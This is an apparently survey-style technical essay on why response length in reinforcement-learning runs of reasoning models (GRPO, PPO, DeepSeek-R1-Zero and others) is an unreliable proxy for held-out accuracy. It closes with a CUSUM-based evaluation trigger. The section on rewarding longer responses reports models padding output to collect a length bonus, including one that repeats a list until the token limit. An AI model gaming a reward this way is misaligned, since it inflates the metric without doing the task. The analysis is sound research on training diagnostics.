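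Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and derived the correction. The gradient of the expected reward does not include division by length or by the standard deviation, so their version, Dr. GRPO, drops both and divides by a constant such as the token limit. They compared the two algorithms by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. Response length rose along with the reward under both, but GRPO kept lengthening responses after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited the increase. On the test benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was maintained.

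The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation gives a problem with success rate $p$ an extra weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is five times as large at 1% success as at 50%, and nearly all responses to a problem with 1% success are wrong.

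The bias also doesn't guarantee that average length will rise. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if right and wrong answers are about equally long, the pressure to lengthen the wrong ones is as strong as the pressure to shorten the right ones. The average probably rises because right answers can shrink only to the length of the shortest working solution, while wrong ones can grow up to the token limit. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a related fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than on right ones alone.

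The true gradient gives every token the full advantage, so the total penalty should grow with response length. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer response also has more tokens, so the total penalty does not shrink. They are right that it stays constant, since 5,000 tokens at a tenth of the weight add up to the same −0.58, but keeping it constant creates the bias.

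They attribute the growth to the token that ends a response. When a single response has a negative advantage, the update lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the last, so the model becomes less likely to stop there. Averaged over many responses, and without the division by length, this effect cancels unless stopping at that point succeeds less often than continuing, because wrong responses that continued get the same penalty. The ending token would then lengthen responses only where longer reasoning solves more problems.

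Using a different algorithm does not necessarily avoid the bias. The formula for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, does not divide by response length. But Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all five do.

The correction can also make responses longer. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried a token-level loss, which divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch and so, like Dr. GRPO, gives tokens the same weight in long and short responses. Average length on the 2024 AIME rose from 5,151 to 6,334 tokens, and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 49.5%. They point out that long responses then have a larger total effect on the update. The correction also removes the pressure to keep right answers short, which may have mattered more in their runs because the starting model already wrote very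 long responses.

### Growth on problems the model already solves

Wu, Chen and colleagues also followed a set of problems that the model solved in every rollout at the start of training. Every advantage on these problems was zero, so they had no direct influence on the updates, but the responses to them still grew longer during reinforcement learning, in both the training and test sets. The responses also grew longer when the same starting model went through supervised fine-tuning instead, so GRPO's division by length can't be the only cause.

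Responses to easy problems probably get longer because the model uses the same weights for all problems. On hard problems, words such as "wait" and "however" often begin more reasoning that helps, so training makes them more common. The habit then carries over to easy problems, where the extra reasoning only rechecks a correct answer. Wu, Chen and colleagues found that the number of such words rose on problems the model always solved, and rose more on problems it solved less than 60% of the time. These counts are limited evidence for the explanation, because the list includes everyday connecting words such as "then", "next" and "therefore", and any longer text contains more of those. The number per 1,000 tokens would show whether the model had started using the words more frequently.

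Their remedy shows how much of the length was unnecessary. When all 32 rollouts for a problem are right, the software cuts off any rollout more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average, then scores it again. A rollout that loses its final answer becomes the only failure among 32 and gets an advantage of −5.6, while the others get +0.18. The method changed fewer than 0.5% of responses. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 5,151 tokens on the 2024 AIME, a quarter fewer than the 6,879 it averaged after the same training without it, and accuracy was practically the same (52.2% against 51.5%).

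### Token limits and length rewards

A token limit usually pushes length down. A cut-off response usually counts as wrong, so it gets a negative advantage if any other rollout in its group is right. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 15,498 tokens on the 2024 AIME before training, in an evaluation that allowed 32,768. The training limit was 8,192. Even when outliers were not cut, its average length fell to 6,879 tokens during training, while accuracy rose from 30.0% to 51.5%.

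A token limit that is too tight lowers accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on the 2024 AIME before training and 65.3% after training with the 4,096-token limit.

A low token limit can also hide growth in response length. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, report that responses grew longer only when the limit was high enough, which was 700 tokens for their small model. Raising the limit during a run can raise the average length even if the model hasn't changed. Skywork AI raised its limit in stages from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens. If 10% of responses hit the old limit and all of them run on to the new one, the average rises by about 410 tokens.

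Many developers also add a length term to the reward. In the comparison by Wu, Chen and colleagues, a model trained with LC-R1, a method that rewards compression, wrote about half as many tokens on the 2024 AIME as the starting model, but its accuracy fell from 30.0% to 22.9%. Zhou, Li and colleagues instead rewarded longer responses. Average length grew substantially, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

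In GRPO, even a tiny length term can have a large effect. *EFRame* (2025) notes that when all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, only the length term differs between them. Suppose all eight responses are wrong and the two shortest earn a bonus of 0.01. The mean reward is 0.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0043, so each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, as much as a right answer would get if two of the eight were right. Wrong answers to hard problems then become shorter, even though the shorter ones are no more correct. A bonus too small to see in the reward curve can therefore be the main cause of changes in response length.

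### The starting model

Zhou, Li and colleagues ran GRPO on two versions of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images, using questions about the positions of objects. The base version, which had only been pre-trained, briefly gave shorter responses because training suppressed its habit of writing HTML code. Its responses then lengthened as accuracy rose. Its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, went from 31.4% to 59.5%.

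The instruction-tuned version had already learned from examples to follow instructions. Its responses became much shorter early in training and stayed short, but its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 66.0%. Its reasoning shrank to a generic sentence about what it was going to do, followed by the answer, and Zhou, Li and colleagues doubt that it learned to reason. Even so, this run ended with a higher score than the run with longer responses, so response length did not show which model was better.

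Skywork AI found a similar difference with a much larger model. In the run that started from an instruction-tuned model, response length did not grow in proportion to the reward, and the run later collapsed. In the other run, which started from a model first trained on about 12,000 examples of long reasoning, responses lengthened steadily while both training and evaluation rewards rose. Skywork AI's suggested explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that instruction tuning suppresses words like "Wait", which would leave reinforcement learning with few long attempts to reinforce.

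### When training lengthens responses and when it shortens them

Fatemi and colleagues propose that, in general, wrong answers make responses longer and right answers make them shorter. Training on problems the model never solves should therefore lengthen responses, and training on problems it sometimes solves should shorten them.

PPO assigns the final reward $R$ mostly to the last tokens of a response, and the credit is multiplied by $\lambda$, usually 0.95, for each token further back. The credit adds up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$ for $\lambda = 0.95$, whatever the response length $T$. The software then divides this total by $T$, so if $R$ is negative, a longer response has a smaller penalty per token.

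Their experiments support the rule in several cases. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with PPO on four problems that it never solved, with a reward of −0.5 for every wrong answer, and its responses grew steadily longer. They also trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial success rates averaging 16%, 25% and 38%. Accuracy rose and length fell on all three sets, with both PPO and GRPO. In another run, on only eight problems from the MATH dataset, average response length on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%.

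The rule does less well on the other cases:

| Run | Success on the training problems | Length by the rule | Length observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unsolved problems, PPO | None | Longer | Longer |
| Four unsolved problems, GRPO | None | Longer | Fell below 80 tokens |
| Three sets of AIME problems, PPO and GRPO | Rising | Shorter | Shorter |
| Instruction-tuned 2B image model | Rising | Shorter | Shorter |
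| Base 2B image model | Rising | Shorter | Longer, after a brief drop |
| Skywork AI's model after learning from long examples | Rising | Shorter | Longer |
| Problems solved from the start in *Anti-Length Shift* | Complete | Shorter | Longer |

Fatemi and colleagues attribute the GRPO collapse to a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original probabilities. When all the advantages were zero, this penalty was the only term left in their loss, and short responses probably incur less of it. Many runs, including *DAPO*, leave the penalty out, so groups with only wrong answers have no effect. Fatemi and colleagues add that on a large mixed dataset, length can keep growing as long as the model keeps failing some problems. This may explain why responses to solved problems also get longer, since training on hard problems changes the weights used for both.

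The base image model and Skywork AI's model fit the rule less well, because their responses grew longer as they succeeded more often. The starting point may explain the difference. The reasoning model that Fatemi and colleagues trained already averaged 7,462 tokens on AIME problems it solved and 14,269 on those it failed, so its responses could be much shorter. The base image model started with little or no useful reasoning, and longer attempts probably solved more questions. If so, training moves length towards whatever works best for that model on those problems, which makes responses longer or shorter depending on where the model starts. This explanation fits the four runs with rising success, but nobody has tested it by giving the same model different starting lengths.

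### Logs that separate the causes

The most useful addition to the log is the average length of correct and incorrect responses, recorded separately. On MATH-500, the reasoning model used by Fatemi and colleagues averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. If accuracy rose from 83% to 90% and neither average changed, overall length would fall from about 4,880 to 4,320 tokens. As with entropy, such a fall only reflects the rise in accuracy.

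These averages don't show that long reasoning causes failure, because hard problems produce both long responses and wrong answers. Comparing responses to the same problem is fairer, and GRPO already samples several for each one. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the software can compare the average length of each, leaving out responses that hit the token limit because they are long and nearly always wrong. If the right answers tend to be longer, longer reasoning is probably solving more problems.

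The truncation rate, the share of responses that hit the length limit, shows when the limit is affecting the length curve. A third measurement is the length of responses to problems that the model solved in every rollout at the start. A run that passes through its data several times samples these problems again, so the measurement needs no extra rollouts. The model will have solved some of them by luck and will sometimes fail them later. Failed responses tend to be longer, so the software should compare only correct ones.

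| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Right answers are longer than wrong ones for the same problem, and accuracy rises with length | Longer reasoning solves more problems |
| Wrong answers keep lengthening after the reward has levelled off, while right ones don't | Division by response length in the loss |
| Right answers lengthen on problems solved from the start | Habits carried over from harder problems |
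| Length and truncation rate fall together | Pressure from the token limit |
| Length jumps at the step where the limit rose | The new limit, not the model |
| Length falls in groups where every answer is wrong | A length term in the reward, or a KL penalty |
| Length drops early, along with malformed output or generic reasoning | Habits of the starting model |

Several causes can operate in the same run, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The division by length is the easiest to check, because it is set in the configuration file. In verl, Wu, Chen and colleagues used the setting "seq-mean-token-mean", which averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses.

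## Using response length to estimate held-out performance

Response length can replace a held-out test only if changes in length predict changes in held-out accuracy. The curves of DeepSeek-R1-Zero made this relation look plausible, but later runs suggest that it holds only during some parts of training and sometimes reverses.

### Length and accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published, describes 10,400 steps of GRPO on a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters. The model was rewarded for correct answers and the required format, but not for length. Average response length on the training problems rose throughout the run, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

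The researchers attribute the growth in length "solely" to the model's own adaptation, but they also raised the token limit from 32,768 to 65,536 after step 8,200. Accuracy and length both jumped at that step, the most sudden change in either curve, and the researchers say that the new limit caused both jumps.

The jump in accuracy was probably still a real improvement. The researchers say they capped benchmark responses at 32,768 tokens. If that cap also applied to the AIME evaluations during training, the limit on test responses did not change at step 8,200. Accuracy more likely rose because very long solutions to hard problems had always counted as failures in training, and some of them now earned a reward. The jump in length is harder to interpret, because a higher limit by itself lengthens responses that would have been cut off.

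Apart from that step, both curves rise over most of the run, so a high correlation is almost inevitable. Average length also doesn't show which problems benefited. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. Longer reasoning late in the run can't have added much accuracy on the easy levels.

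### What happens when the limit rises

NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents a similar jump in more detail. The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They trained it on mathematics with a token limit raised in stages from 8K to 16K, 24K and 32K. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the loss did not divide each response's contribution by its length, so two common causes of misleading length curves were absent.

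During the 8K stage, the model learned to shorten its reasoning to fit the limit, and its accuracy fell below the starting level, then took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover. Within 500 steps of the limit rising to 16K, average length rose from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off. The pattern was reportedly similar at 24K and 32K.

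Sampling luck doesn't explain the gain, since the evaluations used 64 attempts per problem and had a reported standard error of 0.7 points. Extra room for longer responses in the test doesn't explain it either, because the evaluations allowed 32,768 tokens. But on a 30-problem exam, a seven-point gain is only about two problems.

Over those 500 steps, accuracy rose by about 2.8 points for each extra 1,000 tokens of response length. That rate did not hold earlier in the same run. The model scored about 55% at the end of the 8K stage, when its responses averaged 4,000 tokens, and 55.5% before any reinforcement learning, when they were longer. Applying the later rate to the starting model would have overestimated its score.

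The higher limit may not explain all of the gains either. Chen, Yang and colleagues also doubled the number of rollouts per problem, from 8 to 16, after the 8K stage, and larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success. A model trained with a 24K limit from the beginning made only minimal gains, so a high limit alone was clearly not enough.

In both runs, the engineers knew they were about to raise the limit, so they could have scheduled an evaluation without looking at the length curve. The curve is still useful after the limit goes up. If length stays flat, most responses were probably already finishing within the old limit, so a jump in accuracy is less likely.

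### The dispute over the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's researchers also reported that the content of the longer responses changed. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and began to re-examine its steps. The researchers use "aha moment" to mean a sudden increase during training in how often the model writes "wait", which they regard as a distinct change in how it reasons. If they are right, a developer could detect a new reasoning skill by counting words such as "wait" in the rollouts.

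The paper's word counts support a weaker claim. Three people chose ten words that suggest reflection, such as "however", "verify" and "mistake". The total count of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its starting level. The paper reports a sudden change only for "wait", which was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

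Those spikes came at about the time the token limit doubled, so they don't establish that the model discovered something by itself. Logging the exact step when the count per 1,000 tokens started to rise would show whether the rise began before the limit changed.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) found no sudden change when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model was already checking its work and exploring alternatives by step 10, and words such as "check" and "verify" became more common over the first 1,800 steps without any jump. Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning probably has no sudden "aha moment", and cite an earlier pilot study in which Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

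*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the same kind of words appeared in the answers of a 32-billion-parameter model. The pre-trained model already used these words when answering AIME problems at step 0, and they became more common with training. This suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened a habit the model had learned in pre-training.

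Together, the two experiments make it more likely that the change in DeepSeek's run was gradual, and DeepSeek's own count of all ten words also fits a gradual change. But neither experiment rules out a sudden change, because DeepSeek's run used a far larger model and lasted much longer.

The words in a response are also an unreliable measure of reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned significantly higher rewards, while those containing "recheck" earned lower ones. They suggest that the model writes "recheck" when it is unsure of its answer, but it may also use the word mostly on hard puzzles. Counting how often the model replaces a wrong intermediate answer with a right one would measure reasoning more directly, though it is harder to automate.

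### Progress with longer and with shorter responses

Xie and colleagues' main run looks like a smaller version of DeepSeek's. Average response length grew almost linearly from 500 to 2,000 tokens in the first 1,000 steps. The final model's accuracy on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 was 125% higher in relative terms than the starting model's, even though it had trained only on puzzles.

Two further runs used the same algorithm and base model. In one, responses got slightly shorter while validation accuracy and reward improved significantly. In the other, responses kept getting longer and neither accuracy nor reward improved. The runs also differed in hyperparameters and puzzle difficulty, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length on accuracy. But a developer choosing between runs may also have to compare ones that differ in several ways, and here the run with growing responses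 would have been the wrong choice.

The starting model probably has a lot to do with which way length moves. Chen, Min and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They took one pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, and fine-tuned it on long reasoning in two ways. One version learned from about 5,000 synthetic examples and the other from about 50,000 responses by DeepSeek-R1. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The table adds two of their other runs:

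| Starting model | Average length before training | Length during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, pre-trained only | About 500 tokens on training problems | Rose | AIME 2024 from 2.1% to 37.1% |
| 7B, synthetic examples | 2,254 tokens on AIME 2024 | Rose steadily | Rose on the training problems |
| 7B, DeepSeek-R1's responses | 15,507 tokens on AIME 2024 | Fluctuated or fell | Rose on the training problems |
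| 1.5B that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 | About 11,600 tokens on AIME 2024 | Fell slightly | AIME 2024 from 28.7% to 39.3% |

Responses grew longer in models that started with short ones but not in those that started with very long ones. Chen, Min and colleagues suggest that the 1.5-billion-parameter model dropped redundant steps it had copied from its teacher. The two 7-billion-parameter models also started with very different accuracy (6.7% and 33.3% on the 2024 AIME), so starting length may not be the only reason their response lengths changed differently.

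So a model that already writes long chains of thought can make good progress while its response length stays flat or falls. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more than ten points that way. A developer who expected growth because of DeepSeek-R1-Zero would have mistaken that run for a failure.

Length is no better for ranking finished models. Chen, Min and colleagues list the length of right and wrong answers for three models of different sizes that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Weighting those lengths by accuracy gives the overall averages:

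| Model size | AIME 2024 accuracy | Length when right | Length when wrong | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28.7% | 6,987 | 13,401 | 11,600 |
| 7B | 52.0% | 7,634 | 19,420 | 13,300 |
| 32B | 70.4% | 8,059 | 14,696 | 10,000 |

The best model has the shortest average response and the middle one has the longest. Correct answers take roughly 7,000 to 8,000 tokens in all three models, so most of the variation comes from how many answers are wrong and how long those wrong answers are.

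Fatemi and colleagues also found that wrong answers were longer on average than right ones, in four models on three benchmarks, including models that don't write long chains of thought. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens when it was right on MATH-500 and 1,107 when it was wrong. The gap was small on science and technology questions from MMLU, with 383 tokens for right answers and 406 for wrong ones. The researchers take the pattern as evidence that concise reasoning and accuracy go together, but much of it could arise because hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes.

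When right answers are shorter on average than wrong ones, a rise in accuracy tends to lower average length. If average length rises along with accuracy anyway, the right answers, the wrong answers or both must have become longer.

### Rewarding longer responses

If longer reasoning caused better reasoning, rewarding length should help. Chen, Min and colleagues tested this by adding a length term to the reward:

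$$R_i = \frac{L_i}{L_{\max}} + c_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, $L_{\max}$ is the token limit, and $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The length term is at most 1, so a wrong answer scores at most 0 and a right answer scores more than 1. The design looks safe because padding can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

Responses got much longer, but accuracy fell. When Chen, Min and colleagues read the samples, they found that fewer responses were finishing before the token limit. This is predictable, because rewarding length pushes the average towards the limit. Response lengths vary around that average, so more of them hit the limit before reaching an answer.

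They also tried subtler ways of encouraging length. One trained only on problems where the right answers were longer on average than the wrong ones. Another trained on a problem's longest right answer and shortest wrong answer whenever the right one was longer. A third left cut-off responses out of training, which had little effect on length. Accuracy fell with all three as well. Only a reward for reasoning words such as "wait" and "verify", counted up to a maximum of 20 per response, lengthened responses without the same loss of accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues conclude that longer responses result from better reasoning and don't cause it, though they still consider length an important indicator of whether training is working.

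Zhou, Li and colleagues gave their small image model a length bonus of 0.001 per token, which lengthened responses but left accuracy roughly flat. Under the 700-token limit of their main run, a response that used every token would gain 0.7, compared with 1 for a right answer. One response about a giraffe in a photograph listed where the giraffe was not (not above the person, not below the person, and so on) and repeated the list until it ran out of tokens.

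On a chart, the length curves from these experiments would be hard to tell from those of a healthy run. Growth in length is therefore useless as a sign of ability if the reward includes a bonus for length, and the same is true of counting particular words if the reward includes a bonus for them. Reading a handful of responses would have exposed the giraffe case immediately, but would help less with padding that resembles careful checking.

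### Penalising longer responses

Long responses are slow and expensive to generate, so some developers train models to write shorter ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), Li and Duo report cutting response length by 20% to 40% across benchmarks, with comparable or higher accuracy. Response length can therefore change a lot with little or no change in test scores.

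The shorter style also spread to tasks outside the training data. After training on mathematics, their model wrote shorter answers to programming, instruction-following and general-knowledge questions, without losing accuracy. They then shortened the reasoning of an agent, a model that works through a task over many rounds with software tools. The agent used 67% fewer tokens and 52% fewer rounds on software-engineering tasks, and its answers to ordinary questions were up to 44% shorter.

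Response length in other domains is not reliable evidence that ability has transferred. If mathematics training changes the length of a model's programming answers, the change may just reflect a writing habit that carried over. Only a programming test can show whether the model has become better at programming.

A penalty can also make length reverse direction during a single run. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), reinforcement learning for Muse Spark, a multimodal reasoning model released in April 2026, maximised correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some evaluations, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then made it solve problems with significantly fewer tokens. After that, its solutions grew longer again and its performance improved further. Meta calls this a phase transition, but does not give token counts, scores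 or step numbers for the three stages in the text.

Meta doesn't explain the reversals in detail, but a constant penalty can produce them. Suppose the penalty costs as much as 2 points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens, and the model can answer in 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. The extra 6,000 tokens are then worth using only if they add more than 12 points. With invented success rates, the stages could look like this:

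| Stage | Success with 2,000 tokens | Success with 8,000 tokens | Gain from the longer answer | Length that training favours | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 8,000 | 50% |
| Middle | 75% | 80% | 5 points | 2,000 | 75% |
| Late | 80% | 97% | 17 points | 8,000 | 97% |

Accuracy improves at every stage, but length rises, falls and rises again. At 8,000 tokens, accuracy could be 50% or 97%, so no formula based only on length can determine it. A formula fitted to the early stage would also predict a drop in accuracy when responses get shorter, although the model had become much better at short answers.

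Muse Spark is the most useful evidence here on a recent model from a large developer, even without figures. Meta also reports that accuracy on a held-out evaluation set grew smoothly with more reinforcement learning. The reversals in response length probably happened during that smooth growth, and if so, they were false signs of a jump or setback in capability.

### When a length curve is worth reading

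A rise in response length is most likely to reflect better reasoning when the model starts with short responses, the reward contains no length term, and the token limit stays fixed and rarely cuts a response off. The main reason left for the model to write more is then that longer attempts succeed more often. Chen, Min and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run nearly meets these conditions, although they raised its token limit from 8K to 20K during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero meets them reasonably well up to step 8,200, apart from any effect of dividing the loss by response length.

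The mix of training problems also has to stay the same. Suppose easy problems take 3,000 tokens and hard ones take 9,000. If the share of hard problems goes from 20% to 60%, average length rises from 4,200 to 6,600 tokens with no change in the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues saw a rise of almost exactly this size after raising their limit to 16K. Such shifts in the mix are common. In their 24K stage, the same team compared training on all 49,000 problems with training on only the 2,200 that their model had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts. A developer who switches to harder problems partway through will probably see average length jump, but can keep the jump out of the measurement by tracking length on a fixed set of problems.

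Even under good conditions, response length is better for estimating whether held-out accuracy is rising or falling than for estimating the accuracy itself. The accuracy gain that accompanies an extra 1,000 tokens varies between models and shrinks as a model nears its maximum accuracy. To estimate accuracy from length, a developer has to fit the relation between them to accuracy measurements from the same run, then check whether the fit predicts the next measurement before relying on it. The fit becomes invalid once the length limit, the reward or the mix of problems changes.

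None of these runs shows that length changes before accuracy. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, both jumped at the same step. Chen, Yang and colleagues place both changes within the same 500 steps, so length could have changed 50 or 100 steps before accuracy.

A flat or falling length curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because many successful runs have had flat or falling curves. Length fell in Chen, Min and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter run, in the better of Xie and colleagues' two runs and in the middle of Muse Spark's training, while the models kept improving. Falling length is therefore no reason to assume that a model has stopped improving, and in a run with a length penalty it may mean that the model now needs fewer tokens for problems it used to find hard.

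## Deciding when to run a full evaluation

A fall in response length can mean that a model now needs fewer tokens or that a length limit is cutting its reasoning short. Changes in reward and entropy are just as ambiguous on their own. Reading the three curves together rules out some explanations, and a few quick checks rule out more. The developer still needs a trigger, a rule fixed before the run that specifies when the remaining explanations justify a full evaluation, because someone judging the curves by eye can find a reason to evaluate, or not to, in almost any chart.

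### Reading the three curves together

The three curves can each rise, fall or stay flat, which gives 27 combinations. The table lists the ones an engineer is most likely to see. A curve is flat if its average over the last 50 steps differs from its average over the previous 50 by no more than the usual variation between such averages.

| Reward | Entropy | Length | Usual explanations | Cheapest next check |
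|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Down | Up | Ordinary progress in a model that began with short responses | Accuracy on a fixed mix of problems, against the forecast |
| Up | Down | Flat or down | Ordinary progress in a model that already wrote at length; cleaner output | Share of malformed and cut-off responses |
| Up | Up | Any | A method that the model rarely used has begun to succeed; an entropy bonus; a raised upper clipping limit | The configuration file, then a few newly successful responses |
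| Up | Flat | Any | Progress under an entropy target; a scoring flaw; an extra reward term | Plain accuracy, logged apart from the other reward terms |
| Flat | Down | Flat or down | Most groups are all right or all wrong; a small or narrow training set | Share of groups in which every rollout scored the same |
| Flat | Any | Up | Division by response length in the loss; a length bonus; a higher token limit | Length of right and wrong answers to the same problems |
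| Flat | Flat | Flat | Every training problem solved; learning has stopped; successes too rare to show | Number of full successes in the last 50 steps |
| Down | Up | Up | Harder problems have entered the batches; output is breaking down into gibberish | Accuracy by problem source, then a few responses |
| Down | Down | Down | Collapse onto a short stock answer, because of a length term or a KL penalty | A few responses, then the reward terms |

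Reward and response length rise while entropy falls during a large part of many successful runs, so this pattern is no reason to evaluate at any particular step. The size of the movement matters more, so that row refers to the forecast. Flat readings on all three signals aren't reassuring either, because reward in the DELTA run on robot programs looked flat for hundreds of steps before it jumped.

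Even when a configuration change explains a shift in a training metric, an evaluation is still needed. When NVIDIA's researchers raised their token limit, response length jumped as a result, but accuracy also jumped.

### Measurements that narrow down the cause

The share of groups with identical scores shows how many prompts still provide a learning signal. Some logs instead record the reward's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). Ghosh and colleagues saw this fall sharply in the GSM8K runs in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, then stabilise after about 500 steps, by which time most of the accuracy gain had occurred. Much of that fall may only reflect the rise in reward. With 1/0 scoring and a success rate of $J$ on every problem, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-J)/J}$, so it drops from 2 to 0.5 as accuracy goes from 20% to 80%. The share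 of identical groups is more informative because it also depends on how the successes are spread over the problems.

A second measurement is the distance between the current model and the starting one, usually the KL divergence:

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and the software averages $D$ over the tokens of the rollouts. If the starting model was split 50/50 between two tokens and the current one is split 90/10, $D$ is 0.37 nats at that position. Unlike entropy, KL divergence reflects a change in which token the model prefers. If the model goes from 90/10 in favour of one token to 90/10 in favour of the other, its entropy stays the same but $D$ is 1.76 nats.

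A model with a larger KL divergence isn't necessarily more accurate. On GSM8K, the most accurate of Ghosh and colleagues' three models had relatively low KL divergence, while the other two had higher divergence with occasional spikes. On the ARC science questions, the most accurate model had a large KL divergence. A developer can therefore compare a run's KL divergence with earlier runs of the same model, but not with runs of other models.

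The truncation rate has the same restriction. The most accurate model on GSM8K wrote 450 to 500 tokens per response, against 150 to 180 for the others, and was the only one with persistent truncation, especially early in training. Khatri and colleagues' larger runs, however, usually got worse once the rate reached 10% to 15%. A rising rate deserves more attention than a high one, since a rate that has been steady from the start can't explain a new change in reward.

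### Whether these panels warn before the reward does

Verma claims that when a run is going to fail, five neglected metrics usually show signs of it 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve does. They are entropy, reward together with its standard deviation, KL divergence, gradient norm before clipping and, for agents that use tools, the share of responses that can't be parsed. He considers entropy the most predictive.

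He advises setting a limit for each panel before the run and acting when the panel crosses it. For entropy, he suggests acting when it stays below 0.10 nats for about ten steps in a row. For KL divergence, he suggests a maximum of about 0.5. He calls these values starting points and tells readers to measure their own.

The evidence comes from one author's small runs, and in his chapter on these panels he doesn't report how many runs crossed a panel's limit without anything going wrong. Results from Jin et al. suggest that such runs are common under some settings. Their models trained with two or four updates per batch ended far below Verma's floor but scored about as well as the model that stayed above it. However, He et al. found that early collapse hurt longer runs, so the floor may still be useful for a run with thousands of steps left.

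The lead time may also be shorter than it looks. If the reward trails changes in the model by 50 to 100 steps, as Verma estimates, a panel that changes 30 to 100 steps before the reward may be changing at about the same time as the model.

For capability jumps, the bigger difficulty is that the claim concerns failing runs. A failing run often loses variety, so the responses become alike, results within each group stop differing, and the gradient shrinks or spikes. A new ability need not develop that way. Before the DELTA jump, for instance, the few successes in thousands of rollouts would barely have changed an average over all tokens. The panels are worth logging to protect the run, but Verma's figure can't be used as an estimate of how much warning a developer would get of a new skill.

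### Building a trigger

A trigger meant to catch capability jumps should start from accuracy, because entropy and response length can both change a lot while accuracy stays the same. The most useful measure is plain accuracy on fresh problems mixed into the training batches. Including 16 of these per step gives 160 over ten steps, so the standard error is at most 4 percentage points. The developer compares each ten-step accuracy with a forecast fitted to earlier ones and divides the difference by the standard error to get $z_t$.

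The simplest rule is to evaluate whenever one reading is three standard errors above the forecast. With normally distributed noise, this gives one false alarm in about 740 readings. But the rule is slow to detect small jumps. If accuracy rises by 4 points and stays there, each reading has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit, so the average wait is 44 readings, or 440 steps.

A cumulative-deviation test detects small lasting changes sooner by adding up the evidence. This kind of test comes from factory quality control, where it goes by the name CUSUM. The software keeps a running sum:

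$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum shrink when readings stay near the forecast, and the sum never goes below zero. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, eight readings might look like this:

| Reading | Standard errors above forecast | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
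| 5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5.8 (alarm) |

None of the eight readings is close to three standard errors, but together they would be unlikely by chance. With these settings, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 readings, or 9,300 steps. A lasting 4-point jump triggers an alarm after about 10 readings on average, and an 8-point jump after about 4.

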